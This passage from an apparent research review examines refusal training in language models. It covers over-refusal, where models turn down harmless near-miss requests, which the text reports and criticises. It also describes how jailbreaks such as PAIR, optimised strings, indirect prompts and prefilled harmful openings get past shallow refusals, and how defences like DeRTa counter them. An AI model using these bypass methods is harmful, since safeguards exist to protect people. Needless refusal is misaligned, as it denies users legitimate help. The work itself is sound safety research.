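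They then tested each model on 2,999 other prompts from the same collection. They chose most of these for being close to the training prompts and picked 384 at random. For each prompt, they sampled ten replies both before and after fine-tuning. A judge model, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, labelled each reply as refusing, complying or ambiguous, and they dropped the ambiguous ones.

The distance is measured in a straight line from a test prompt's embedding to the nearest training prompt's embedding, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The embeddings come from the model before fine-tuning, so the training couldn't change the distances. Of the three kinds of embedding reported, the one that gave the clearest results averages the model's internal activity over its layers and takes the main direction of variation across the prompt's tokens.

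For this embedding, the best-fitting curve was flat near the training prompts, then sloped down to a second flat stretch. The table's last two columns give the heights of both flat stretches.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Average gain (points) | After, near training prompts | After, far from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.9% | 80.8% | 50.9 | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral | 12.1% | 85.6% | 73.5 | 96% | 57% |
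| Qwen | 28.5% | 73.6% | 45.1 | 87% | 26% |

These are large drops. The averages alone would make the training look very successful, largely because so many test prompts are close to the training examples.

The curve, with its two flat stretches, also differs a bit from the sharp ball in the mathematical model. Protection faded gradually over a range of distances, and more than half of Mistral's replies to distant prompts were still refusals. So $\varepsilon$ is at best a rough measure of how far protection reaches.

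The researchers ran three checks to make sure fine-tuning hadn't simply broken the models. Accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 2 percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, changed by less than 5% on ordinary text. The fine-tuned models refused at most one of 30 harmless requests.

The first two checks are reassuring about general ability, but the third is weak. One refusal in 30 is compatible with a true rate above 10%. More importantly, all 30 requests were plainly worded, while the training prompts were all disguised and harmful. The models may have started refusing disguised harmless requests too, as in the WildJailbreak runs without harmless examples. If so, some of the refusals near the training prompts were triggered by the disguise.

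### Whether the gain falls too

A fall in refusal rates with distance from the training prompts doesn't by itself show that training helped less on distant prompts. The original model might already have refused those prompts less often, in which case raising every rate by the same number of points would produce a similar slope. Wang and colleagues plotted the original model's refusal rates for comparison but fitted curves only to the rates after fine-tuning.

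Fine-tuning increased refusals less on prompts far from the training prompts, at least with this embedding. Llama's refusal rate rose by an average of 50.9 percentage points across all test prompts. Far from the training prompts, the fine-tuned model refused only 22% of the time, so training added at most 22 points there, and that much only if the original model never refused. The gain on closer prompts must have been well above 22 points to produce that average. The same holds for Qwen, which gained 45.1 points on average but at most 26 far away, and for Mistral, which gained 73.5 on average but at most 57 far away.

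The slope probably still overstates how quickly the gain faded. Llama's 22% refusal rate on distant prompts is below its 29.9% average before fine-tuning. Unless fine-tuning made Llama worse on distant prompts, the original model must have refused them less often than other prompts. In that case, part of the drop from 100% to 22% existed before fine-tuning.

These results depend heavily on the choice of embedding. With the last token's embedding, the fine-tuned refusal rates far from the training prompts were 49% for Llama, 68% for Mistral and 46% for Qwen, so close to the average gains that they give the argument above very little support. With embeddings averaged over all tokens, the statistical evidence that Mistral's refusals depended on distance at all was much weaker than with the best embedding (a difference of 6.7 instead of 3,667 on the paper's measure of fit). A second Qwen run,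 with rank-2 LoRA, showed no clear overall direction on that measure. Locality is easiest to see with a well-chosen distance metric, and developers may not know in advance which one to use.

Distance from the training prompts may also be confounded with how unusual a prompt is. The researchers picked the training prompts from the densest regions of the dataset so that there would be plenty of close neighbours to test. Prompts far from all 47 are therefore likely to be unusual, and unusual prompts might be harder to fix with any training set. Every run used the same 47 prompts. Training a second copy of each model on prompts from a different region would separate the two explanations. If distance is the cause, the well-protected region should move with the training prompts.

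The tiny training set also limits the conclusion. Other studies used hundreds or thousands of refusals, and a model trained on 47 examples repeated 34 times can easily learn their peculiarities. A larger and more varied set would leave fewer prompts far from any training example, so the same local behaviour might do much less damage in practice. The main results also come from one random seed and LoRA with rank 1 or 2. Full fine-tuning changes far more weights and could generalise better or worse.

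Relying on a single judge model is a smaller concern, because its errors would have to vary with distance to create the slope. This is possible. Wang and colleagues chose a large judge partly because smaller ones missed soft refusals, such as lectures or replies in character, at rates that varied with distance. Human labels for a sample of near and distant prompts would be a good check.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that a small amount of narrow refusal training protects nearby prompts more than distant ones. It is much weaker evidence about how steeply protection falls under a developer's full training run. All the test prompts came from one dataset, so even the most distant ones may be closer to the training data than a new kind of attack would be.

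### Failing to secure a single topic

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *The Evaluation Game*, had earlier found a similar pattern with far more training data and only one thing to forbid. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, they tried to stop models from helping users build a bomb. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave specific, usable details well beyond what Wikipedia contains, and people made the final judgement.

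The researchers first tested seven commercial models of the time that had ordinary safety training. Most resisted 321 existing jailbreaks on this topic. But a prompt the researchers wrote by hand, which approached the topic indirectly, worked on every model in at least two out of ten tries with slight adjustments.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary data and refusals to 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, which covered many kinds of harm, including this one. They trained three versions with different proportions of attacks. The table gives the attack success rates.

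| Model | Existing jailbreaks | Hand-written prompt | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 11% attacks in the mixture | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% attacks | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% attacks | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The training also stopped PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request based on the target's replies. PAIR produced 338 suspicious replies from the original model but only one from the three fine-tuned versions combined, and that one was a false alarm. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because the prompts PAIR writes closely resemble those in the training set.

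This fits the idea of local protection well, because fine-tuning blocked attacks that resembled the training data but left gaps elsewhere, even though the forbidden topic was the same throughout. Some protection did extend to an attack the model hadn't trained on, as the hand-written prompt's success rate fell from 100% to between 10% and 60%. Each of those figures is based on ten replies, so the apparent trend towards worse protection with more attack data may well be noise.

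The standard was also strict, because a model failed if even one attack worked. All three versions failed, although the one with the most attack data failed only on the hand-written prompt and gave one borderline reply to an optimised string. These are 2024 models, so their exact success rates are mainly of historical interest.

Every way of training the model itself left at least one gap, so Wang, Hughes and colleagues turned to a separate classifier that reads both the request and the reply. One of the 321 existing jailbreaks still beat it consistently. Such classifiers are now commonly added to refusal training, but the *AdaptiveGuard* tests showed that they also need updating when new attacks appear.

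### Broad protection from plain requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against purely local protection. It tested a defence on five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The defence blocked most disguised harmful requests, although the only harmful requests it learned from were plainly worded. Its training set had 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, even fewer than in *The Evaluation Game*.

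AttentionSwitch leaves all the model's original weights alone. It acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The method picks 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a positive number, making its contribution stronger or weaker. For a chosen head, the multiplier is

$$\alpha = \exp\!\left[\lambda \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^\top w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

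where $\tilde{q}$ is the head's normalised query vector (which helps determine what the head attends to), $d$ is the length of that vector, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = \log 5$, the multiplier lies between 1/5 and 5. It varies with the prompt and with each token. Training chooses the heads and learns the multipliers together, and the method applies them only while the model processes the prompt, before it starts to write.

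AttentionSwitch uses almost the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but instead of altering weights throughout the model, it learns roughly 10,000 numbers that turn existing components up or down. It also takes its training targets from the model's own outputs, using refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones.

Obidov and colleagues tested the result on 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally between nine types: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR, and six methods of optimising strings of tokens. They repeated the training with harmful examples from only one type at a time. The table shows averages over the five models; the figures for the undefended models are calculated from the individual results.

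| Harmful prompts in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Optimised strings only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three types | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests alone did almost exactly as well as training on all three types. The averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the prompts. Optimised strings are also a fairly easy test of transfer from plain requests, since the original request is usually still readable next to the string.

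The results on reworded requests are more impressive. Training only on plain requests raised the average rejection rate from 57% to 94% for human-written jailbreaks and from 49% to 94% for PAIR, so the model must have learned more than the wording of the 15 plain requests. It also can't have learned from the training data that disguised requests are harmful, because none of the harmful examples were disguised. But the researchers didn't test disguised harmless requests, so the defence may still be rejecting some unusual prompts for the wrong reason.

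This looks inconsistent with the WildJailbreak result, where plain-only training transferred poorly to disguised requests. The difference is probably due to the starting models. The WildJailbreak model had no other refusals in its fine-tuning data, whereas Obidov and colleagues started with chat models, four of which already rejected more than 93% of plain harmful requests. Their 15 examples may have made an existing refusal response easier to trigger, which is a much smaller change than teaching a model what to refuse.

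The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less convincing, because high rejection rates from badly damaged models are little evidence of transfer. After full fine-tuning on 30 examples that included all three types of harmful prompt, the models rejected 96.14% of the harmful test prompts, about as many as with AttentionSwitch. But they gave helpful replies to only 24.64% of ordinary requests, and four of the five fell to about 24% on MMLU, roughly the score expected from guessing. Models fine-tuned with LoRA rejected 95.63% of the harmful prompts and still answered 67.60% of ordinary requests.

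Fine-tuning doesn't have to do this much damage, even with very little data. In *The Evaluation Game*, rank-1 LoRA kept MMLU accuracy within 2 points after training on 47 prompts. The baselines in the AttentionSwitch paper are therefore probably worse than careful fine-tuning would be. Obidov and colleagues ran the plain-only experiment only for their own method, so it is unknown whether well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 plain requests would transfer as far.

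So the two papers don't directly contradict each other. The generalisation range depends on the training procedure, and AttentionSwitch may have a much larger range than rank-1 LoRA. Testing both methods on the same models and prompts, and plotting refusal rates against distance, would show whether it does. The AttentionSwitch results are already good evidence against the stronger claim that a defence trained on a few harmful prompts can only protect against closely similar prompts.

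The attacks behind the 96.44% weren't adapted to the defence. The undefended models scored exactly the same in the main test and in a later adaptive one, which implies that the main test reused attacks built against the original models. In the adaptive test, the researchers ran PAIR and one of the string-optimising methods directly against the defended models, which had again been trained on 15 plain harmful requests. The average rejection rate was 85.23%, compared with about 95% for the same two kinds of attack in the plain-only results above. The undefended models averaged 59%, so most of the benefit remained, but it varied widely. Adaptive PAIR still succeeded on 22% of requests against the defended Llama, down from 29% without the defence.

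## Why refusal-trained models turn down harmless requests

A model trained on refusals may also refuse prompts similar to its training examples, which is useful only if those prompts are harmful. Harmless prompts can be just as similar. A model that refuses them has usually overfitted too, because it has learned to refuse prompts with some feature that its harmful examples share other than the harm itself.

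Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on these six invented rows:

| Prompt | Target reply |
|---|---|
| Can you help me write a fake review of my own café? | Refusal |
| Can you help me forge a doctor's note for a day off? | Refusal |
| Can you help me hide flood damage from a car buyer? | Refusal |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Answer |
| Suggest a name for a grey cat. | Answer |
| Explain how bread rises. | Answer |

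One rule that fits all six rows is to refuse requests to deceive people. Another is to refuse anything that starts with "Can you help me". If each reply is a single choice between refusing and answering, and a model following either rule gives the right choice a probability of 0.99, each row adds about 0.01 to the loss. The total is about 0.06 under both rules, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the first. A model that learned the second rule would refuse "Can you help me write a thank-you letter?" but comply with "Write a fake review of my café", so the same mistake causes over-refusal and leaves an easy jailbreak.

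Real models are more likely to learn a mixture of the two. In the simplest case, a model adds one weight to its refusal score for harm and another for the phrase, and both weights start at zero. The two features always occur together in these rows, so every update changes both weights equally. A harmless request containing the phrase then has half as much added to its refusal score as a harmful request containing it.

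Training on thousands more questions about cats and bread wouldn't fix this unless some of them contained the phrase. Adding one request for help writing an honest café review, along with a helpful answer, would do much more, because the phrase rule gives that answer a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss, while the deception rule adds only 0.01. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones are called near misses here.

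### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues call these misleading features refusal triggers. They define a trigger as whatever remains of a harmful training request after removing the cues that directly express harmful intent. For instance, the triggers in the request for a fake testimonial video are the mentions of making a video and endorsing a product, and the words "Can you help me".

GPT-4o extracted the refusal triggers by listing the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewriting the request with only the changes needed to make it harmless. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely. A rewrite was kept only if GPT-4o would answer it. Each trigger is therefore a complete harmless prompt, so the method can't identify which words in it cause the refusal.

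They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 8B, which had refused only 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. This is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals might refuse almost anything. When training put most of the weight on harmless rows ($\alpha = 0.2$), the model still refused 71% of the triggers.

GPT-4o also reworded the triggers at three levels, the loosest of which could omit any of the people, things or events in the original. At $\alpha = 0.2$, refusals fell to 71%, 64% and 45% as the wording moved further from the original. The original model had refused fewer than 4% at every level, so the training must have caused the differences between levels. But 45% is a very high refusal rate for harmless prompts that only loosely resemble the training data. The model may have started refusing prompts in general, as well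 as reacting to triggers.

Xue and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's activations on triggers with its activations on ordinary requests from Koala, a set of dialogue prompts. The ordinary requests it refused produced activations more similar to those for the triggers than the requests it answered did. This fits the explanation, but the activations came from the later layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. If they already encode the coming refusal, any two refused prompts will have similar activations, whatever caused the refusals.

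### Which harmless examples help

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread of refusals to near misses through gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change to make a reply more likely. In simplified form, one training step on a harmful prompt $x$ changes the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x') \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x)$$

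where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also teaches it to refuse $x'$.

Lu and colleagues tracked a related similarity measure on 25 harmful prompts, 25 near misses and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and near misses was high from the start and hardly changed during fine-tuning. The model's refusal rates on both rose together.

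Giving near misses the correct answers in the training data only partly solves this. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, consider the margin $m$ by which a model prefers refusing a near miss to answering it, measured in log-probability. A step on a batch of harmful rows changes that margin by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta \,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}) \cdot \bar g_{\text{harmful}}$$

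Here $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the loss gradients for refusing and answering the near miss, and $\bar g_{\text{harmful}}$ is the combined gradient of the harmful rows. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful rows had very similar gradients, so their effects added up. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity to how repetitive refusals are. These gradients were also closer to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{answer}}$, which makes $\Delta m$ positive. So every batch of refusals tends to push the model towards refusing near misses, even when the dataset labels them correctly.

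The gradients of ordinary harmless examples had little similarity to those of harmful examples, so training on the ordinary ones probably does little to counter the push toward refusal. Training on a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, paired with a real answer, directly lowers the refusal margin for that prompt and should also lower it for similar prompts.

Xue and colleagues tested this by changing the harmless half of the training mixture. One version used about 22,000 rows from Alpaca, and the other used only 248 harmless rows built from the triggers. The table shows some of the results for the Llama 3 variant, which was trained with either SFT or reinforcement learning from a rule-based reward.

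| Training | Koala requests refused | School maths problems refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| SFT, Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| SFT, trigger-based rows | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, trigger-based rows | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

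The trigger-based rows reduced over-refusal a lot with about a ninetieth of the data. But in the SFT runs, the models refused harmless requests more often than before training in nine of ten comparisons across two models. Xue and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that refusals fell below the original model's level. Harmful answers also became more common than with Alpaca, although the study's phrase matching may have overcounted them.

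The SFT comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of Xue and colleagues' trigger-based version. The SFT model refused 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary answers, so its training run was almost certainly badly balanced. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 Alpaca rows and 1,000 refusals, and those models failed to comply with between 28% and 66% of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts. That is still a lot of over-refusal, but much less than 99.9%, and two of the three models did about as well as or better than the trigger-based version. The studies used different models and refusal data, so this shows only that training on Alpaca doesn't have to produce such bad results.

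The reinforcement learning runs are more informative. With Alpaca data, the model answered nearly all ordinary requests but refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, as one would expect if generic data mainly prevents refusals of generic requests.

An even better test compared trigger-based examples with looser rewordings of them. When the second and third levels of rewording were the harmless SFT data, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, respectively, while harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. The loosest rewordings did no better than Alpaca. This is fairly strong evidence that resemblance to the harmful examples matters, because that resemblance was the main thing that changed.

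Adding a few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to a large dataset may still not be enough to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to their training mixture, such prompts made up only about 1% of the rows. Compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 53% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, stayed at 59% for Llama 3 8B, and fell slightly for a smaller Qwen model. Even on XSTest, whose harmless prompts were in the training data, compliance rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

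Chen and colleagues used a much higher proportion, with 100 near misses in 500 rows. Plain SFT on this set raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with hard OR-Bench prompts from 26% to 66%. Compliance also rose from 76% to 92% on OKTest, a set of near misses from a source outside the training data. On JailbreakBench, another test of harmful requests, the model's safety score stayed at 96%. But Gemma 7B's compliance with hard OR-Bench prompts dropped from 62% to 58%, though it improved on some other tests. Both were chat models that already refused, and they did no run without near misses, so the results can't show how much of the change the near misses caused.

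The training method also matters. The 250 XSTest prompts helped much more when Lu and colleagues used them before refusal training, in a separate stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The larger Qwen model's compliance on OR-Bench then reached 71%, and its score on harmful requests barely changed (94% instead of 95%). The extra stage also reduced general ability somewhat, with Llama 3 8B's score on a set of science questions falling from 56% to 51%.

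Chen and colleagues instead removed the part of each near miss's gradient that overlapped with the main directions of the refusal gradients, and added a similar separation objective. With these changes, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 77% of hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 66% with plain SFT, and did no worse on JailbreakBench.

### FalseReject

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a much larger set of near misses, with about 16,000 prompts on 44 sensitive topics. One language model extracted people, places, objects and concepts from known harmful prompts. A second model used these to write a prompt meant to look unsafe but be harmless. A third judged whether the prompt was really unsafe, and the second model used that judgement to make its next attempt look more suspicious. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of four chat models refused it and a final check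 confirmed that it was harmless.

Each target reply acknowledges that the request could have safe and unsafe readings, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and ends with a reminder to take care. For example, one prompt asks which secret ingredients food companies use to make children dependent on chocolate spread. The reply explains ordinary ingredients and why people enjoy sugar and fat, and suggests where to take concerns about manufacturers.

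Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 rows from Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, with and without 1,300 added FalseReject rows. They measured the "useful safety rate", which for harmless prompts is the share of replies that are full answers or safe partial answers. With the FalseReject rows, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's test prompts and from 45% to 65% on hard OR-Bench prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 66% to 99% and from 53% to 77% on the same two sets. Adding the rows hardly changed the models' general ability.

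The near-perfect scores on FalseReject's own prompts partly reflect training on prompts from the same generator, so the smaller but still substantial gains on OR-Bench are better evidence of transfer. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare adding the 1,300 near misses with adding 1,300 more Tulu rows, but a baseline already trained on 12,000 general rows would probably have gained little from more of them. The result fits the theory that near misses help more than generic data, although the unusual style of the replies may explain some of the gain.

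The useful safety rate counts both refusals and safe partial answers to harmful prompts as successes. A model that gave the same kind of careful partial answer to every prompt, harmful or harmless, would therefore score 100% on both kinds without distinguishing between them. The FalseReject replies train models to answer in something close to this style. It may be a good way to handle ambiguous requests, but the high scores don't show that the models learned which requests are harmful.

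Zhang and colleagues tested whether the training weakened resistance to jailbreaks by running up to four automated attacks on three of the models, using 200 harmful prompts. Attack success fell slightly in all 11 comparisons. Against Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.5% for optimised strings and from 87% to 84.5% for the strongest attack. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise with 200 prompts. The results are decent evidence that jailbreaks didn't become much easier, but these models were very easy to jailbreak both before and after the training.

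### Counting both kinds of error

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the supervised fine-tuning runs by Xue and colleagues, the Llama 3 variant trained with Alpaca answered none of JailbreakBench's harmful requests but refused 96% of their harmless counterparts. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they trained Llama 3 8B only on worked examples of reasoning. It gave useful replies to 98% of hard OR-Bench prompts but safe replies to only 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Averaging the two error rates doesn't fix the problem, since a model that refuses everything and one that answers everything both average 50%.

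Some models refuse many harmless requests and also give unsafe replies to harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. One of them, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave unsafe replies to 12% of the toxic ones. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two error rates were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.03), and Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two errors are effectively independent.

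That conclusion is too strong. With 21 models, a correlation this small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.4. More importantly, comparing models from different developers can hide a trade-off within each model, because some developers' models do better on both measures. Lu and colleagues followed single training runs and found that refusals of harmful prompts and near misses rose together, which is the trade-off a developer faces when deciding how much refusal data to add.

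A study of refusal training should at least report how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that resemble them, measured before and after training with the same judge. The harmful and harmless prompts should have the same form, because testing only plain harmless questions can miss over-refusal of disguised ones, as it did with WildJailbreak. The study should report refusals of ordinary requests separately and, for agents, count the harmless tool calls they fail to make.

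Measuring over-refusal and harmful answers at only one setting per method often isn't enough to compare methods. In the reinforcement learning runs above, switching from Alpaca to trigger-based rows cut refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts but tripled the rate of harmful answers. Giving refusals less weight in the Alpaca run might have produced a similar trade-off. Measuring both errors at several settings, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did for different amounts of Egida data, would show whether a method reduces over-refusal at the same level of safety.

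The choice of test set also affects how serious over-refusal looks. Eight models refused an average of 6% of OR-Bench prompts but about 40% of FalseReject's test prompts, partly because the FalseReject test set includes only prompts that some model had already refused. By September 2026, the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated for the six models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). Low refusal rates on those sets are now weak evidence that a new training method has solved over-refusal.

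### Disagreement about what is harmless

Judges agree fairly well on whether a reply is a refusal. Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of 0.99 between the over-refusal rates measured by two judge models, but only 0.36 between the rates of harmful compliance they measured. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelling replies to XSTest agreed 90% to 95% of the time. A trained classifier matched their labels about as often (88% to 95%), and phrase matching did so somewhat less often (84% to 88%).

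Partial answers cause more trouble because studies classify them differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge not to count a reply that answers only part of a request as a refusal, whereas Röttger and colleagues gave partial refusals their own category. The choice of rule can make a large difference. For the Phi-4 models, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of harmless prompts answered at least in part was roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher than the share answered in full.

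Some prompts are hard to label as harmless or unsafe. XSTest's unsafe prompts include a request for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. The harmless prompts in FalseReject's test set include a question about how to encourage women to put traditional family values ahead of careers in male-dominated fields. Reasonable people could disagree with either label. Under strict scoring, a model that refused both or answered both would get one of them wrong.

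Three annotators reviewed each candidate prompt for FalseReject's test set. The researchers kept a prompt only if the annotators judged that at least part of it was unsafe or sensitive and that a qualified answer would be better than a refusal. So these "harmless" prompts are ones that people thought a model should answer with care, and a full answer without any caution could be the wrong reply to some of them.

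*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreements between language-model annotators to three causes: mistakes in following the task (such as labeling the prompt instead of the reply), unclear policies, and different values. Better instructions can reduce such mistakes, and a more detailed policy can settle how to treat hypothetical scenarios, but neither will make people with different values agree on how much sexual information a model should give. A developer who trains on near misses has to choose an answer to such questions, so the measured over-refusal rate partly depends on whether the test's makers chose the same one.

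## What the training changes inside the model

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may learn a narrower rule than the developer intended. Researchers who have looked inside the model offer two main explanations. One is that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of the reply. The other is that refusal depends on a simple internal signal, which an unfamiliar prompt may fail to trigger.

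### The first few tokens of the reply

Refusals tend to open with the same words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The opening words of a refusal largely determine the rest of the reply, even in a model with no safety training. When the researchers made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining text presumably contains many apologies followed by no help, so a developer can make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

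To check whether real safety training does this, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured how differently the two models predicted the next token at each position $k$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

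Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so a chat model continues a harmful answer much as its base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output 42.1% of the time when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first 40.

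The loss allows training to change only the start of a harmful answer, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pushing the first token's probability close to zero makes the whole answer very unlikely, even if the later tokens' probabilities stay the same. The training data doesn't correct this, because people don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for them.

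Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a gradient-based explanation. Training changes the weights less for tokens the model already predicts with high probability, so the predictable words after an opening "Sorry" have little effect. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradients of the predictions at those positions are smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. Under further assumptions, both SFT and DPO then mainly change the predictions for the early tokens.

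The proof describes an idealised case. In the two Llama base models tested, the probability of later tokens rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The gap in the training data is probably the more important cause, because gradients on later refusal tokens, however large, only train the model to continue a refusal.

If the problem is that refusals usually come at the start of a response, training on refusals placed after harmful text should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, along with ordinary instructions. The refusal came first half the time and otherwise followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. When attackers started the model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, their success rate fell from 42.1% to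 2.8%. The success rate of optimised attack strings on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, and general quality dropped only slightly.

Lyu and colleagues repeated this training and compared it with training on the same refusals in their usual place. They also tested a version that places harmful text at varied points inside a refusal and trains the model to return to refusing. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer after 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text.

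| Refusal data | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Later in the reply, 25 tokens | Later in the reply, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied points | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

This is strong evidence that the position of refusals in the training data matters, because the researchers changed their position and kept the requests the same. Models trained to recover from harmful openings also overfit in a new way. They recovered much less reliably when the harmful text came later in the reply or was longer than the 50 tokens used in training.

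Newer training methods can spread the change over more of the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and the KL divergence stays high throughout replies to harmful requests and low in replies to general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before deciding whether to answer, and the divergence is spread across that assessment. These measurements show that training changed later tokens, but not that the changes made the model safer.

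### Decoupled Refusal Training

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) developed a training method to remove this dependence on position. They first ran 800 attack prompts through Llama 3 8B Instruct. Refusal words appeared within the first five tokens in 478 replies and later in only two. A decision this early can be based only on the prompt, which is a serious weakness when the harm becomes clear only later in the answer.

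Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses a harmful request $q$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat r$. Its loss has two parts, averaged over the data:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})$$

Suppose the harmful answer is 200 tokens long. For the first part, the training code cuts it at a random point, say after 60 tokens, and trains the model to write the full refusal from there. Qi and colleagues used a very similar method. For the second part, the code trains the model to give the word "sorry" a high probability at each of the 200 positions. A single answer therefore provides 200 examples, rather than one, of switching to a refusal. The harmful tokens serve only as context, and the loss never rewards the model for producing them.

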